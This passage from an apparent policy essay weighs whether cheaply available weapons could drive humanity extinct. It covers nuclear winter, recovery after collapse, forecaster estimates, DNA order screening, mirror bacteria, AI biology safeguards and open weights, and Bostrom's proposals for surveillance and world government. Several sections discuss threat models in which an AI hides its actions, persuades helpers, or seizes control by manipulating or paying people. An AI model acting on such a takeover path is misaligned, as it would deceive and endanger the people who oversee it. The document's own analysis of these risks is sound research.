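| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing | Fewer helpers, but the same secrecy until the attack |
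| The ability to carry on without people to maintain it | Food, transport and supplies after society has collapsed |

Low prices help an attacker most with the second and third requirements. A lone attacker who can buy or make a weapon does not have to seize a missile base or recruit a factory's workforce, and has fewer people to keep quiet. But a campaign that has to reach the whole world is much harder to hide than a single purchase.

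Cheaper weapons don't make the objective any more common, and the last requirement may be harder for people to meet than for machines. Human attackers need to eat, can catch the disease and depend on the same collapsing economy as their victims. Cooper's model includes a version of this difficulty, since each attack also kills potential attackers. Many independent groups with cheap weapons might together keep up the attacks for a while, even if no single group lasted long, but they would be hitting the people who were easiest to reach.

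Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally. The team still advised against halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is so uncertain. It recommended research on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. Apart from the AI safety research, these measures would also reduce the harm a human attacker could do.

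### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on such threats, replied the following month in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that RAND had no reason to assume a very advanced AI would use only three methods, and that people cannot reliably judge what something much cleverer than them can do by predicting its plans.

Its main objection was that conquerors seldom kill everyone. After the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered to Germany. On the Observatory's figures, that is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that won control in the same way could then cause extinction by any means, over any length of time. It might not need force if it could manipulate people's beliefs or pay them.

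One reader objected that this changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied techniques that could kill everyone. Others asked for a concrete example. The Observatory answered that even simple technology is enough for genocide once somebody controls a population.

The reply is serious when the attacker is a single AI or a government, but it does little to support the argument about cheap weapons. Rotterdam fell to an army that was already invading and could occupy the country afterwards. If millions of people can get the same weapon, none of them can use it to rule for long, because their subjects and rivals have it too. The control the Observatory fears would require one side to have a near-monopoly on the weapon, which is the opposite of wide access. A frightened population might give a government that monopoly in return for protection, and a permanent tyranny would be an existential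 catastrophe, but that danger comes from the response to the weapons.

### Hunger after nuclear war

Indirect deaths could greatly exceed direct ones. Smoke from burning cities might rise into the stratosphere, where no rain would wash it out, and could then block sunlight for years, an effect called nuclear winter. Florian Jehn wrote Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* in February 2026 for a United Nations scientific panel. It describes climate models in which the cooling starts within weeks, reaches both hemispheres and is worst two to three years after the war.

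ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, who estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States. Five billion deaths would be four times Bostrom's population threshold but would leave about three billion people alive.

Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade would stop and that people would adapt very little. Other researchers whom Jehn cites assumed continued trade, large-scale food aid and a rapid switch to crops and other foods that need less warmth and light. They found that these measures could prevent many of the famine deaths, perhaps all. Jehn sees no physical or technical reason why humanity could not grow enough food. Governments might still ban food exports, as some did on a much smaller scale during the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008.

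Researchers also dispute how much a nuclear war would cool the climate. The cooling depends on how much soot modern cities would produce, and published estimates range from too little to cause a nuclear winter to enough to guarantee one. Scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory predict milder effects, but outsiders cannot easily check their calculations. Much of the research that predicts severe effects comes from a small group and relies on the same simulations.

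The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to their effects on society. It also criticised many earlier studies for assuming wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, an assumption that no longer fits the world's arsenals. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000 detonations. Its remit excluded radioactive fallout.

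Some places would escape the worst effects. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines New Zealand, where a severe nuclear winter might lower temperatures by up to 5°C. Crop yields there would fall by 8 to 61 per cent, depending on the scenario. New Zealand has about five million people and normally grows far more food than they eat. Even a 61 per cent loss would probably leave enough food for many times the few thousand people in Vermeer's estimate.

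All this also applies to cheap nuclear bombs. At a million deaths per attack, it would take 1,230 city attacks to reach Bostrom's threshold, which is between the academies' scenarios of 400 and 2,000 detonations. If the attacks came close together and started large fires, famine could kill more people than the bombs. If they were spread over decades, much of the soot from earlier attacks would settle before later ones. The effects on wild ecosystems and on the climate after 20 years are poorly understood, so nobody can exclude a worse outcome, but billions of people survive in the existing famine estimates.

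### How few people could start again

In research funded by the Forethought Foundation, Luisa Rodriguez asked whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. She judged extinction unlikely in all three cases she considered.

| Share killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Her view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
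| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She thought extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. The highest death toll in the easy nukes calculation, 40 to 45 per cent of humanity, is slightly below that of her first case, though the ruined cities and possible famine would resemble her second.

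Rodriguez expects stored food and other supplies to last the survivors one to ten years, long enough to learn how to farm and fish. One to two billion people are already subsistence farmers. She puts the minimum viable population, the number needed to keep enough genetic diversity, at between 100 and 1,000 people. A smaller population would not be certain to die out. About ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, although they have inherited higher rates of several diseases.

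Her main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups, so that a drought or epidemic which destroyed one would miss the others. If there are n groups and each has an independent chance p of dying out:

chance that every group dies out = pⁿ

If eight million people survived in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 45 per cent, but that assumes a group the size of a small city would almost certainly die out completely.

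The weak point, as Rodriguez acknowledges, is the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there were even a 5 per cent chance of a single cause that killed every group, such as a disease that all of them eventually caught, the risk of extinction would be at least 5 per cent however many groups there were. Disease and severe cooling are the kinds of harm that separate groups would share.

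Modern people might also fare worse than their ancestors. Rodriguez describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition, for example, died in the Arctic because they lacked skills that the Inuit had. Some of her other evidence is thin. She researched the section on living without modern food, water and power for five to ten hours, using popular books, newspaper articles and experts. In her worst case, she expects later shocks to leave only tens of thousands of people alive, which is a narrow margin against extinction.

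There is historical evidence about losses on the scale of her middle case. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas. Indigenous peoples survived, despite conquest and the loss of much of their land. No comparable evidence exists for a loss of 99.99 per cent.

### Collapse that lasts or comes back

Rodriguez deliberately left out a second catastrophe and centuries of stagnation, and these are the best remaining reasons for pessimism. According to The Sociable, the RAND report similarly argued that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster, so extinction could follow even if enough people had survived to recover.

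Permanent collapse would itself be an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define it as the lasting loss of the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, even if people remain alive. Survivors could avoid it without rebuilding today's institutions. Anyone who predicts permanent collapse therefore has to explain why survivors would not recover over thousands of years, given that people invented farming independently in several parts of the world. Depleted mines and oil fields might slow recovery, but survivors would also inherit scrap metal and books.

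*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* simulates ten futures over 1,000 years. After a collapse, a civilisation loses part of its technology and lies dormant for up to a century before it starts again with some of its resources. Depending on the scenario, it is active for between 38 and 100 per cent of the time. The results depend most on how fast it uses up resources and what share it regains after a collapse. The inputs are assumptions, and the model is built so that every collapsed civilisation recovers, so the paper offers no evidence about whether a real one would.

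Repeated collapse, as in the pessimistic ending of the easy nukes story, is easier to imagine than permanent collapse. If each collapse carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction, extinction would become as likely as not after 69 collapses, or about 34,500 years if each cycle took 500 years. At 10 per cent per collapse, it would take seven cycles, or 3,500 years.

Devastation could therefore make eventual extinction highly likely, but only if humanity never found a defence or a better way to control the weapon in all that time. Survivors would also have an advantage over the first civilisation, because they would know which invention had destroyed it. If the weapon needed laboratories and specialists, the tacit knowledge would probably be lost when the people who had it died, so the danger would return more slowly than if survivors could rebuild the weapon from written instructions alone.

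### What forecasters expect

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for separate forecasts of catastrophe and extinction. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9 and 1 per cent.

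Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, breaks down the superforecasters' medians by cause. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe shows roughly how likely they thought a catastrophe was to end in extinction.

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
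| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The last column is only approximate, because a ratio of two medians may not match any one person's view. Still, the gap between AI and the other causes is large, and it fits RAND's fourth requirement. A nuclear war eventually runs out of weapons and an epidemic runs out of people it can reach, while a capable AI might keep killing.

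Toby Ord gave engineered pandemics a one in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming century, more than 300 times the superforecasters' figure for extinction. Ord's definition is broader and his period slightly longer, but that explains only part of the difference. ÓhÉigeartaigh compares Ord's estimate with a 2017 paper in which two other researchers called the chance of extinction from an engineered disease "extremely low".

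It is not yet clear which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the AI progress that happened, compared with 24.6 per cent from the experts. But overall the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy on these short-term questions was unrelated to forecasters' views of the long-term risks.

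*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest figures, from a different panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15 per cent. Both optimists and pessimists thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to bring protective measures before a tenth of humanity died.

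The 2026 summary includes no estimate for extinction. If the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk were the same as in the 2022 medians, a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe would imply a chance of extinction of about 1.7 per cent using the superforecasters' ratio and 4.5 per cent using the experts'.

### How much cheap weapons would add

For any weapon, the risk can be split in two:

chance of extinction = chance of catastrophe × chance that a catastrophe ends in extinction

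Cheaper weapons mainly raise the first factor, the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose engineered diseases became so easy to make that the chance of a catastrophe from them this century rose a hundredfold, from the superforecasters' 0.8 per cent to 80 per cent. If the second factor, the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction, stayed at 1.3 per cent, the chance of extinction would rise from 0.01 to about 1 per cent. If the second factor were 3.9 per cent, the figure Clancy derived from the specialists' answers about engineered pandemics, the chance of extinction would be about 3 per cent. Either would be an appalling risk, but neither is close to the near-certainty in the argument's conclusion.

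The second factor might change. Where many people have the weapon, later attacks could reach communities that escaped the first, and weakened survivors could starve or die in another disaster. If one catastrophe in four ended in extinction, the result in the same example would be 20 per cent. But each attack would also kill or scatter possible attackers and give the remaining communities more reason to isolate themselves, which would make extinction less likely.

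There is fairly strong evidence that humanity would survive weapons that destroy one place at a time, including cheap nuclear bombs. If they became common, devastation could be very likely, but extinction would require a chain of famine, further catastrophe and failed recovery. The chance that devastation would lead to extinction is therefore probably a few per cent at most over a generation, though repeated collapses could raise it over thousands of years.

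Self-spreading weapons are the harder case, because one release might kill everyone, which thousands of bombs could not do. Estimates of the extinction risk from these weapons differ by a factor of hundreds because researchers disagree about whether any such weapon could reach isolated communities. Keeping a few communities supplied and ready to isolate would therefore reduce the risk of extinction even if nobody could prevent the first attack.

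## Targeted policies: DNA order screening, the call not to make mirror bacteria, and defences

A policy can be worth having even if it weakens only one step of the argument about cheap weapons. The chances of the five steps multiply, so halving any one of them halves the chance of extinction. Four policies that each halved a different step's chance would cut a 1 per cent risk to about 0.06 per cent. Halving a chance gets much harder once so many people have a weapon that somebody is almost certain to use it, so these policies do the most good before a weapon becomes common.

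| What the policy changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fewer capable actors | Screening DNA orders, not making mirror bacteria, limits on AI help with biology |
| Lower chance of use | Reporting suspicious orders, tracing attackers |
| Less harm per attempt | Early detection, protective equipment, cleaner indoor air |
| Better survival | Refuges, food reserves |

### Checking orders for DNA

No ingredient in biology is as scarce as the material for nuclear bombs, but made-to-order DNA comes closest, since many laboratories buy it from specialist companies. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, describes such DNA as an outstanding chokepoint.

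The DNA synthesis industry acted before governments did. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace concern about synthetic DNA to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. In the mid-2000s, private groups wrote screening software that companies could use voluntarily.

DNA suppliers use software to compare the requested sequence with a list of sequences linked to dangerous microbes and toxins. If something matches, staff check whether the customer is a real person at a real institution, and whether that person's work explains the order. In guidance described in ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, the American health department asks everyone who passes on DNA containing listed sequences to verify the recipient and keep a record.

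The software performs well in tests. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues, researchers from Microsoft, screening companies and DNA suppliers, reported in *Science* that they had tested it on thousands of sequences designed by AI. After an update, the programs flagged on average 97 per cent of the sequences most likely to be dangerous. The researchers gave the sensitive details to a non-profit that vets anyone who asks for them.

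The usual objection to screening is that a buyer could go to a supplier that doesn't do it. Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 address this. It wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to check both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants policies that leave malicious buyers unsure which suppliers would let an order through, while keeping prices low and delays short for everyone else.

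If both percentages were met exactly and buyers chose suppliers at random, about 72 per cent of dangerous orders would fail. If every capable actor needed one such order and tried only once, the number of capable actors would fall to 28 per cent of its earlier level, and by the survival formula the median survival time would be about 3.6 times longer. That is a useful gain, but it would be much smaller if buyers could tell which suppliers screened, hence the goal of keeping them uncertain. The formula ignores the risk to buyers of having a failed order reported.

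Screening DNA orders costs little compared with other weapons controls. SecureDNA, a foundation that the biologist Kevin Esvelt co-founded, offers its software free, so a supplier pays mainly for staff to follow up matches. Customers face delays when the software flags harmless work.

### Screening law in December 2026

On 5 November the White House issued a national DNA screening policy, replacing a 2024 framework. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's article *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records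 for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the laboratory. These machines may run only jobs that a verified screening program has authorised. NIST will test software and suppliers itself, whereas suppliers used to vouch for themselves. A violation can end a researcher's funding immediately and bar them from federal money for up to five years, and it can count against the whole institution.

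The policy is enforced through grant conditions, so it does not apply to privately funded work, and a later administration could change it. NTI wants Congress to pass a law that covers every supplier. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a Senate bill by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would require all suppliers selling to American customers to screen orders, with audits and adversarial tests. A House bill, introduced on 31 August, is in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and NTI hopes for a single bill early in that Congress.

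The industry largely supports a law requiring screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter whose signatories include leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to sign, because they compete with firms that save money by not screening.

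In guidance published in October 2024, the British government asked DNA suppliers to check orders and customers, and asked buyers to choose suppliers that do. The guidance is not legally binding.

The European Commission proposed compulsory screening on 16 December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. Suppliers would have to verify who their customers are and why they need "biotechnology products of concern", according to IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act proposal* (2026). Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers held their first debate on the regulation in June 2026. In November the European Parliament voted on a companion measure on genetically modified micro-organisms, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The regulation containing the screening rules is still a proposal.

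The European Commission admits that it had no time for a full impact assessment before proposing the act, and promises a separate cost-benefit analysis. RAND has used a single cost-benefit model to compare several ways of organising European screening.

American rules may also affect foreign suppliers, because they want American customers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks that making screening a condition of access to the American market could spread it around the world faster than diplomacy would. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

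### The call not to make mirror bacteria

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things on Earth use only one form of most of their main building blocks. The amino acids in proteins are left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, and none are known in nature.

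In December 2024, 38 scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They warned that human, animal and plant defences might barely respond to a mirror bacterium, because immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either, so it could spread widely and might be impossible to remove. The scientists judged that nobody could make one for at least ten years. They asked researchers not to try to make one, and funders not to pay for such work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

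Several signatories were close to the work. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up the project. John Glass, a synthetic biologist, later called making mirror life "a very, very bad idea" (Ireland 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

According to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, researchers met to discuss mirror life at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reports that some scientists want governments to ban or heavily restrict the research. The moratorium is still only a recommendation, and no international treaty forbids making a mirror organism.

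Scientists have seldom decided against a whole technology before it existed. In 1974 biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments, but resumed them within about a year under safety rules. Leo Szilard could not persuade every physicist to keep quiet about fission, when governments were close to war and each feared that the other would build a bomb first. Mirror bacteria were easier to give up because they were years away, no army was waiting for them, and scientists can make most of the useful products, such as longer-lasting drugs, from mirror molecules without a living mirror organism.

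If nobody makes mirror bacteria, there are no capable actors and no risk from them. A norm against making them also helps after the technology becomes possible. Suppose 20 laboratories could one day make mirror bacteria and each had a 1 per cent chance a year of doing so. The chance that at least one did would be 18 per cent a year. If the norm cut each laboratory's chance to 0.01 per cent, the total would be 0.2 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that the norm has to persuade nearly everybody, including people who think the danger is exaggerated.

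Some biologists doubt that a mirror bacterium could find enough food to thrive. The 38 scientists considered this and concluded that nobody should rely on it starving, since the harm could be irreversible. Another objection is that a public warning draws attention to a dangerous idea. But biologists had already discussed mirror life for decades, and a warning given ten years early reaches the researchers who might do the work before their careers and grants depend on it.

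Deciding which research to restrict is harder. The call covers only whole organisms that can reproduce, but some research on mirror molecules would make such an organism easier to build. Ireland finds that preventing mirror life is harder than one might expect.

### Limits on AI help with biology

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests about biology, and run separate filters that scan conversations and block harmful ones. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported an automated test in which such filters stopped more than 95 per cent of attempts to get forbidden answers, compared with 14 per cent for the same model without them. Amodei says the filters account for close to 5 per cent of the total cost of running some of the company's models. Filters can also block harmless questions from legitimate researchers. Companies can reduce this problem by checking who researchers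 are and giving approved ones fuller access.

Forecasters think such limits could make a large difference. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biosecurity experts for the yearly chance of a human-caused outbreak that killed more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI models matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which they had already done. If companies kept such models under their own control with strong safeguards, and the law required DNA screening, the median fell to 0.4 per cent. These were opinions about the combined policies, so they don't separate the effect of safeguards from that of screening.

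Those safeguards depend on the company running the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so anyone can run the model on their own computers and alter it. A developer can't withdraw published weights. Publishing weights also lets independent researchers inspect the model and small organisations adapt it, and no company can cut them off or read their questions.

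Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a mathematical model to compare four policies: controlled access, early access for chosen defenders followed by public release, public weights with safeguards, and public weights with few restrictions. The starting point is that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get the same capability. Skilled adversaries may steal it, build their own or use a foreign equivalent. Each group acquires a substitute at a constant rate λ, so the average wait is 1/λ years, and:

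chance of having a substitute after t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

If future harm counts for less at a discount rate ρ, then controlled access prevents this share of the harm a group would do with a published model:

share prevented = ρ ÷ (λ + ρ)

| Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one within two years | Share of harm prevented, with ρ = 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Never get one | 0% | 100% |
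| 10 years | 18% | 33% |
| About 1 year | 85% | 5% |
| 3 months | over 99.9% | 1% |

Controlled access loses most of its value against an adversary who would get the capability within a year anyway. It can do harm if defenders take longer than the adversary to find a substitute. In Commey's baseline, skilled adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average for a substitute, and ordinary defenders wait about 1.43 years.

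Early access helps defenders only if they put the model to use before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders took six months on average and the developer published the weights after a year, defenders would be in time about 64 per cent of the time, assuming adversaries find a substitute at the baseline rate. Waiting longer to publish could raise this to at most 68 per cent, because by then nearly all the remaining failures would come from adversaries who had found a substitute.

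Commey does not conclude that developers should publish weights. Opportunistic attackers, who have few skills and little money, matter most in the argument about cheap weapons. They may have no substitute for the weights, so they would get almost the whole benefit of a release. Public weights also create a permanent risk, which Commey counts separately. Each of the four policies comes out best for some input values, and the results depend strongly on the ranges Commey chose, so the model can't settle which policy is right.

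The case for control is stronger in biology than in hacking. A defender with an open model can find and repair software flaws directly, but a defender who uses one to learn about a virus still has to get a vaccine manufactured. So publication probably helps defenders less in biology, and an opportunistic attacker could do more harm there. Control also gives people time to build defences, and if they use that time, control is more valuable than it appears in the table.

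One possible way round the dilemma is to keep a model from learning the dangerous knowledge. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about hazardous biology out of the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after much more retraining than earlier safeguards had survived, and showed no clear loss in other abilities. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation. We don't yet know whether this works for the largest models, which can infer more of what they weren't trained on.

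### Protection first

Bostrom proposed differential technological development in 2002. Twenty years later, Sandbrink and colleagues, in *Differential Technology Development*, sorted protective technologies by how they reduce risk. Some make a risky technology safer to use, as screening software does for DNA synthesis. Others, such as air filters, limit the damage after something has gone wrong. A third kind replaces a risky method with a safer one, such as making vaccines without live virus.

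AI may widen the gap between attack and defence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI will speed up research most where it can be done by reasoning or simulation, and least where it needs slow experiments, as in drug development. Institutions also add delays. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. Defences that work against any pathogen and are installed beforehand avoid most of these delays.

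AI also helps people build defences. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that this use deserves at least as much attention as the threat.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned the idea into a broader programme in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He calls it d/acc, short for defensive accelerationism, though the "d" can also stand for decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation. Part of his reasoning is that where defence is easy, people can stay safe without a powerful ruler. He gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped its people govern themselves. He presents the programme as an alternative to giving one authority control over dangerous technology.

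The main objection to Buterin's programme is that people often can't tell in advance which technologies will protect. Research on a vaccine can reveal how a virus works, and a program that finds software flaws helps attackers as well as the software's owners. The programme also has a funding problem, because a company that makes city air safer cannot charge everyone who breathes it. Buterin replies that some technologies, such as masks, clearly favour defence, and he proposes new ways to pay for public goods. He has also conceded that defence may not arrive in time. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he discussed an emergency option to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, which would take far more central control than the rest of his programme.

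### Delay, detect, defend

Esvelt, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the same approach to disease in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He expected that thousands of people would soon be able to start a pandemic. His proposals for delay include DNA screening, a treaty against experiments that identify viruses able to cause pandemics, and making laboratories and their insurers liable for catastrophes.

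For detection, he proposes sequencing genetic material from sewage and airports and looking for anything that is growing exponentially. This doesn't require knowing in advance what to look for. Early warning is valuable because outbreaks grow fast. If cases double every three days, a response that starts two weeks earlier faces about 25 times fewer infections.

His defences are mainly physical: protective equipment good enough for essential workers to keep food, water and power going, and lamps that kill germs in indoor air. Their effect depends on the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects:

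new R = old R × share of transmission that each measure lets through

If R is 3, two independent measures that each halve transmission bring it down to 0.75, and the outbreak shrinks. If R is 10, it takes four such measures. These measures would work against every release at once. That is a large advantage over stopping each attempt beforehand, which would need an almost perfect success rate if there were many attempts.

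The evidence for the lamps is good but limited. In 2022 Eadie and colleagues tested far-ultraviolet light, which barely penetrates skin, in a room-sized chamber, where it cut airborne bacteria by about 98 per cent. Real buildings are more complicated, the lamps produce some ozone, and there is less evidence about the effects of decades of exposure. Protective equipment raises fewer doubts. Reusable respirators cost a few tens of dollars each. At $30 each, a government could equip ten million essential workers for $300 million, plus the cost of training the workers and maintaining the masks.

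Critics can reply that this ability hasn't yet spread to thousands of people, and the 2025 laboratory trial with beginners supports them. But most of Esvelt's measures would also help against natural diseases, and the International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world more than $12 trillion in lost output by 2024, so the investment is easier to justify even for somebody who thinks an attack unlikely. A more serious worry is that governments may ignore a warning or let a stockpile expire, as several did with masks before 2020.

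Preparation might also discourage attacks. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, treat the ability to trace an attack as a deterrent, alongside detection, response and recovery. A state has reason not to attack if it expects the attack to fail or to be traced back to it. Neither prospect would deter someone who expects to die and wants as many victims as possible, so deterrence is weakest against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

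### Refuges and food reserves

A refuge lowers the chance that devastation leads to extinction. If a refuge had a 50 per cent chance of surviving in the cases where everyone else died, Clancy's 3.9 per cent figure for engineered pandemics would fall to about 2 per cent. The number of capable actors does not change this calculation unless later attackers seek out the refuge.

Past pandemics provide some evidence that isolation works. In the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa closed the islands to infected ships, and nobody there died of the disease. In nearby Western Samoa, where a ship from New Zealand had landed sick passengers, about a fifth of the people died. Several Pacific island states also kept Covid-19 out for more than a year. Boyd and Wilson (2020) ranked island nations by how well they could preserve a technological society through an extreme pandemic, and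 put Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in 2015 that purpose-built shelters would add little, because the world already has remote peoples, submarines and government bunkers. A shelter would matter only in a catastrophe severe enough to kill everybody else but mild enough to spare people underground, who would later have to come out. This is a good argument against expensive bunkers, but a weaker one against preparing islands that already have farms, ports and people, where the work is mostly border plans, spare parts and exercises. Isolation is also most useful against disease.

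Food reserves would help people survive the famine after a nuclear war, which would reach countries even if they closed their borders. One person needs about 220 kilograms of grain a year if they eat little else, which costs about $55 at $250 a tonne. New Zealand could buy a year's supply for its five million people for less than $300 million, plus the cost of storage. A year's supply for all 8.2 billion people would take 1.8 billion tonnes, well over half of a normal world cereal harvest, and buying it quickly would raise prices for the poorest people now.

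Large reserves are therefore practical for a few countries but not for the world. Switzerland makes importers hold three to four months' supply of staple foods, which costs a little over ten francs per person a year. For everyone else, researchers such as David Denkenberger, who founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, propose preparing to switch quickly to foods that need little sunlight, such as seaweed and sugar made from wood. Stores would then only have to last until production started. Governments would still have to keep trading, and none of these foods has fed a whole country.

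Shelters for leaders could make a government more willing to risk a war, and some people have the same worry about full granaries. A grain store on a remote island is much less likely to have that effect, because it would protect few of the people who decide whether to fight.

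## Universal surveillance and world government: Bostrom's general remedy

DNA screening and a norm against mirror bacteria each address only one kind of threat. Bostrom supports measures like these as a sensible place to start. But nobody knows which dangerous invention will come next, and he argues that only two much larger changes would protect civilisation against most of the possibilities. The first is policing good enough to stop almost every attack before it happens, which would probably mean watching everybody. The second is global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate.

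### Why targeted measures leave gaps

Bostrom finds a gap in each of the narrower options. Secrecy fails because somebody else can make the same discovery. Scientists have seldom tried to censor themselves, though Bostrom admits that completely successful secrecy would leave no public record. A debate about whether to publish certain bird flu experiments may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. Controlling materials works for uranium but not for glass, metal and batteries. Deterrence fails against people who don't care whether they are caught. Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones buys time, but some weapons might keep their advantage over defences even when both are as good as physics allows.

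Despite these objections to relying on targeted measures, such measures could still greatly reduce the risk. Suppose that ten different weapons each had an independent 5 per cent chance of becoming cheap this century. The chance that at least one did would be 40 per cent. Measures that dealt completely with eight of the ten would cut it to about 10 per cent. That might be enough for somebody who feared the general remedy more than the remaining risk.

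### Two kinds of control

Bostrom's first remedy is preventive policing so reliable that no individual or small group could carry out a highly illegal act, even if punishment would not deter them. A state would have to watch its citizens closely enough to stop anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction.

World government is needed partly because one negligent state could undo the protection that surveillance provides. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions of people, every country would have to prevent it. Bostrom compares a country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if the country were otherwise well governed. Governments can also be the attackers. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first, perfect control over private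 citizens would not stop a war. Bostrom thinks such control might even make war worse, since the bloodiest conflicts have depended on states that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their people.

A strong global institution could ban such a weapon and send inspectors everywhere, or keep its own arsenal in case somebody cheated. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation and to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns, so the institution would not have to run schools or set taxes. He does not require it to be democratic. For his hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

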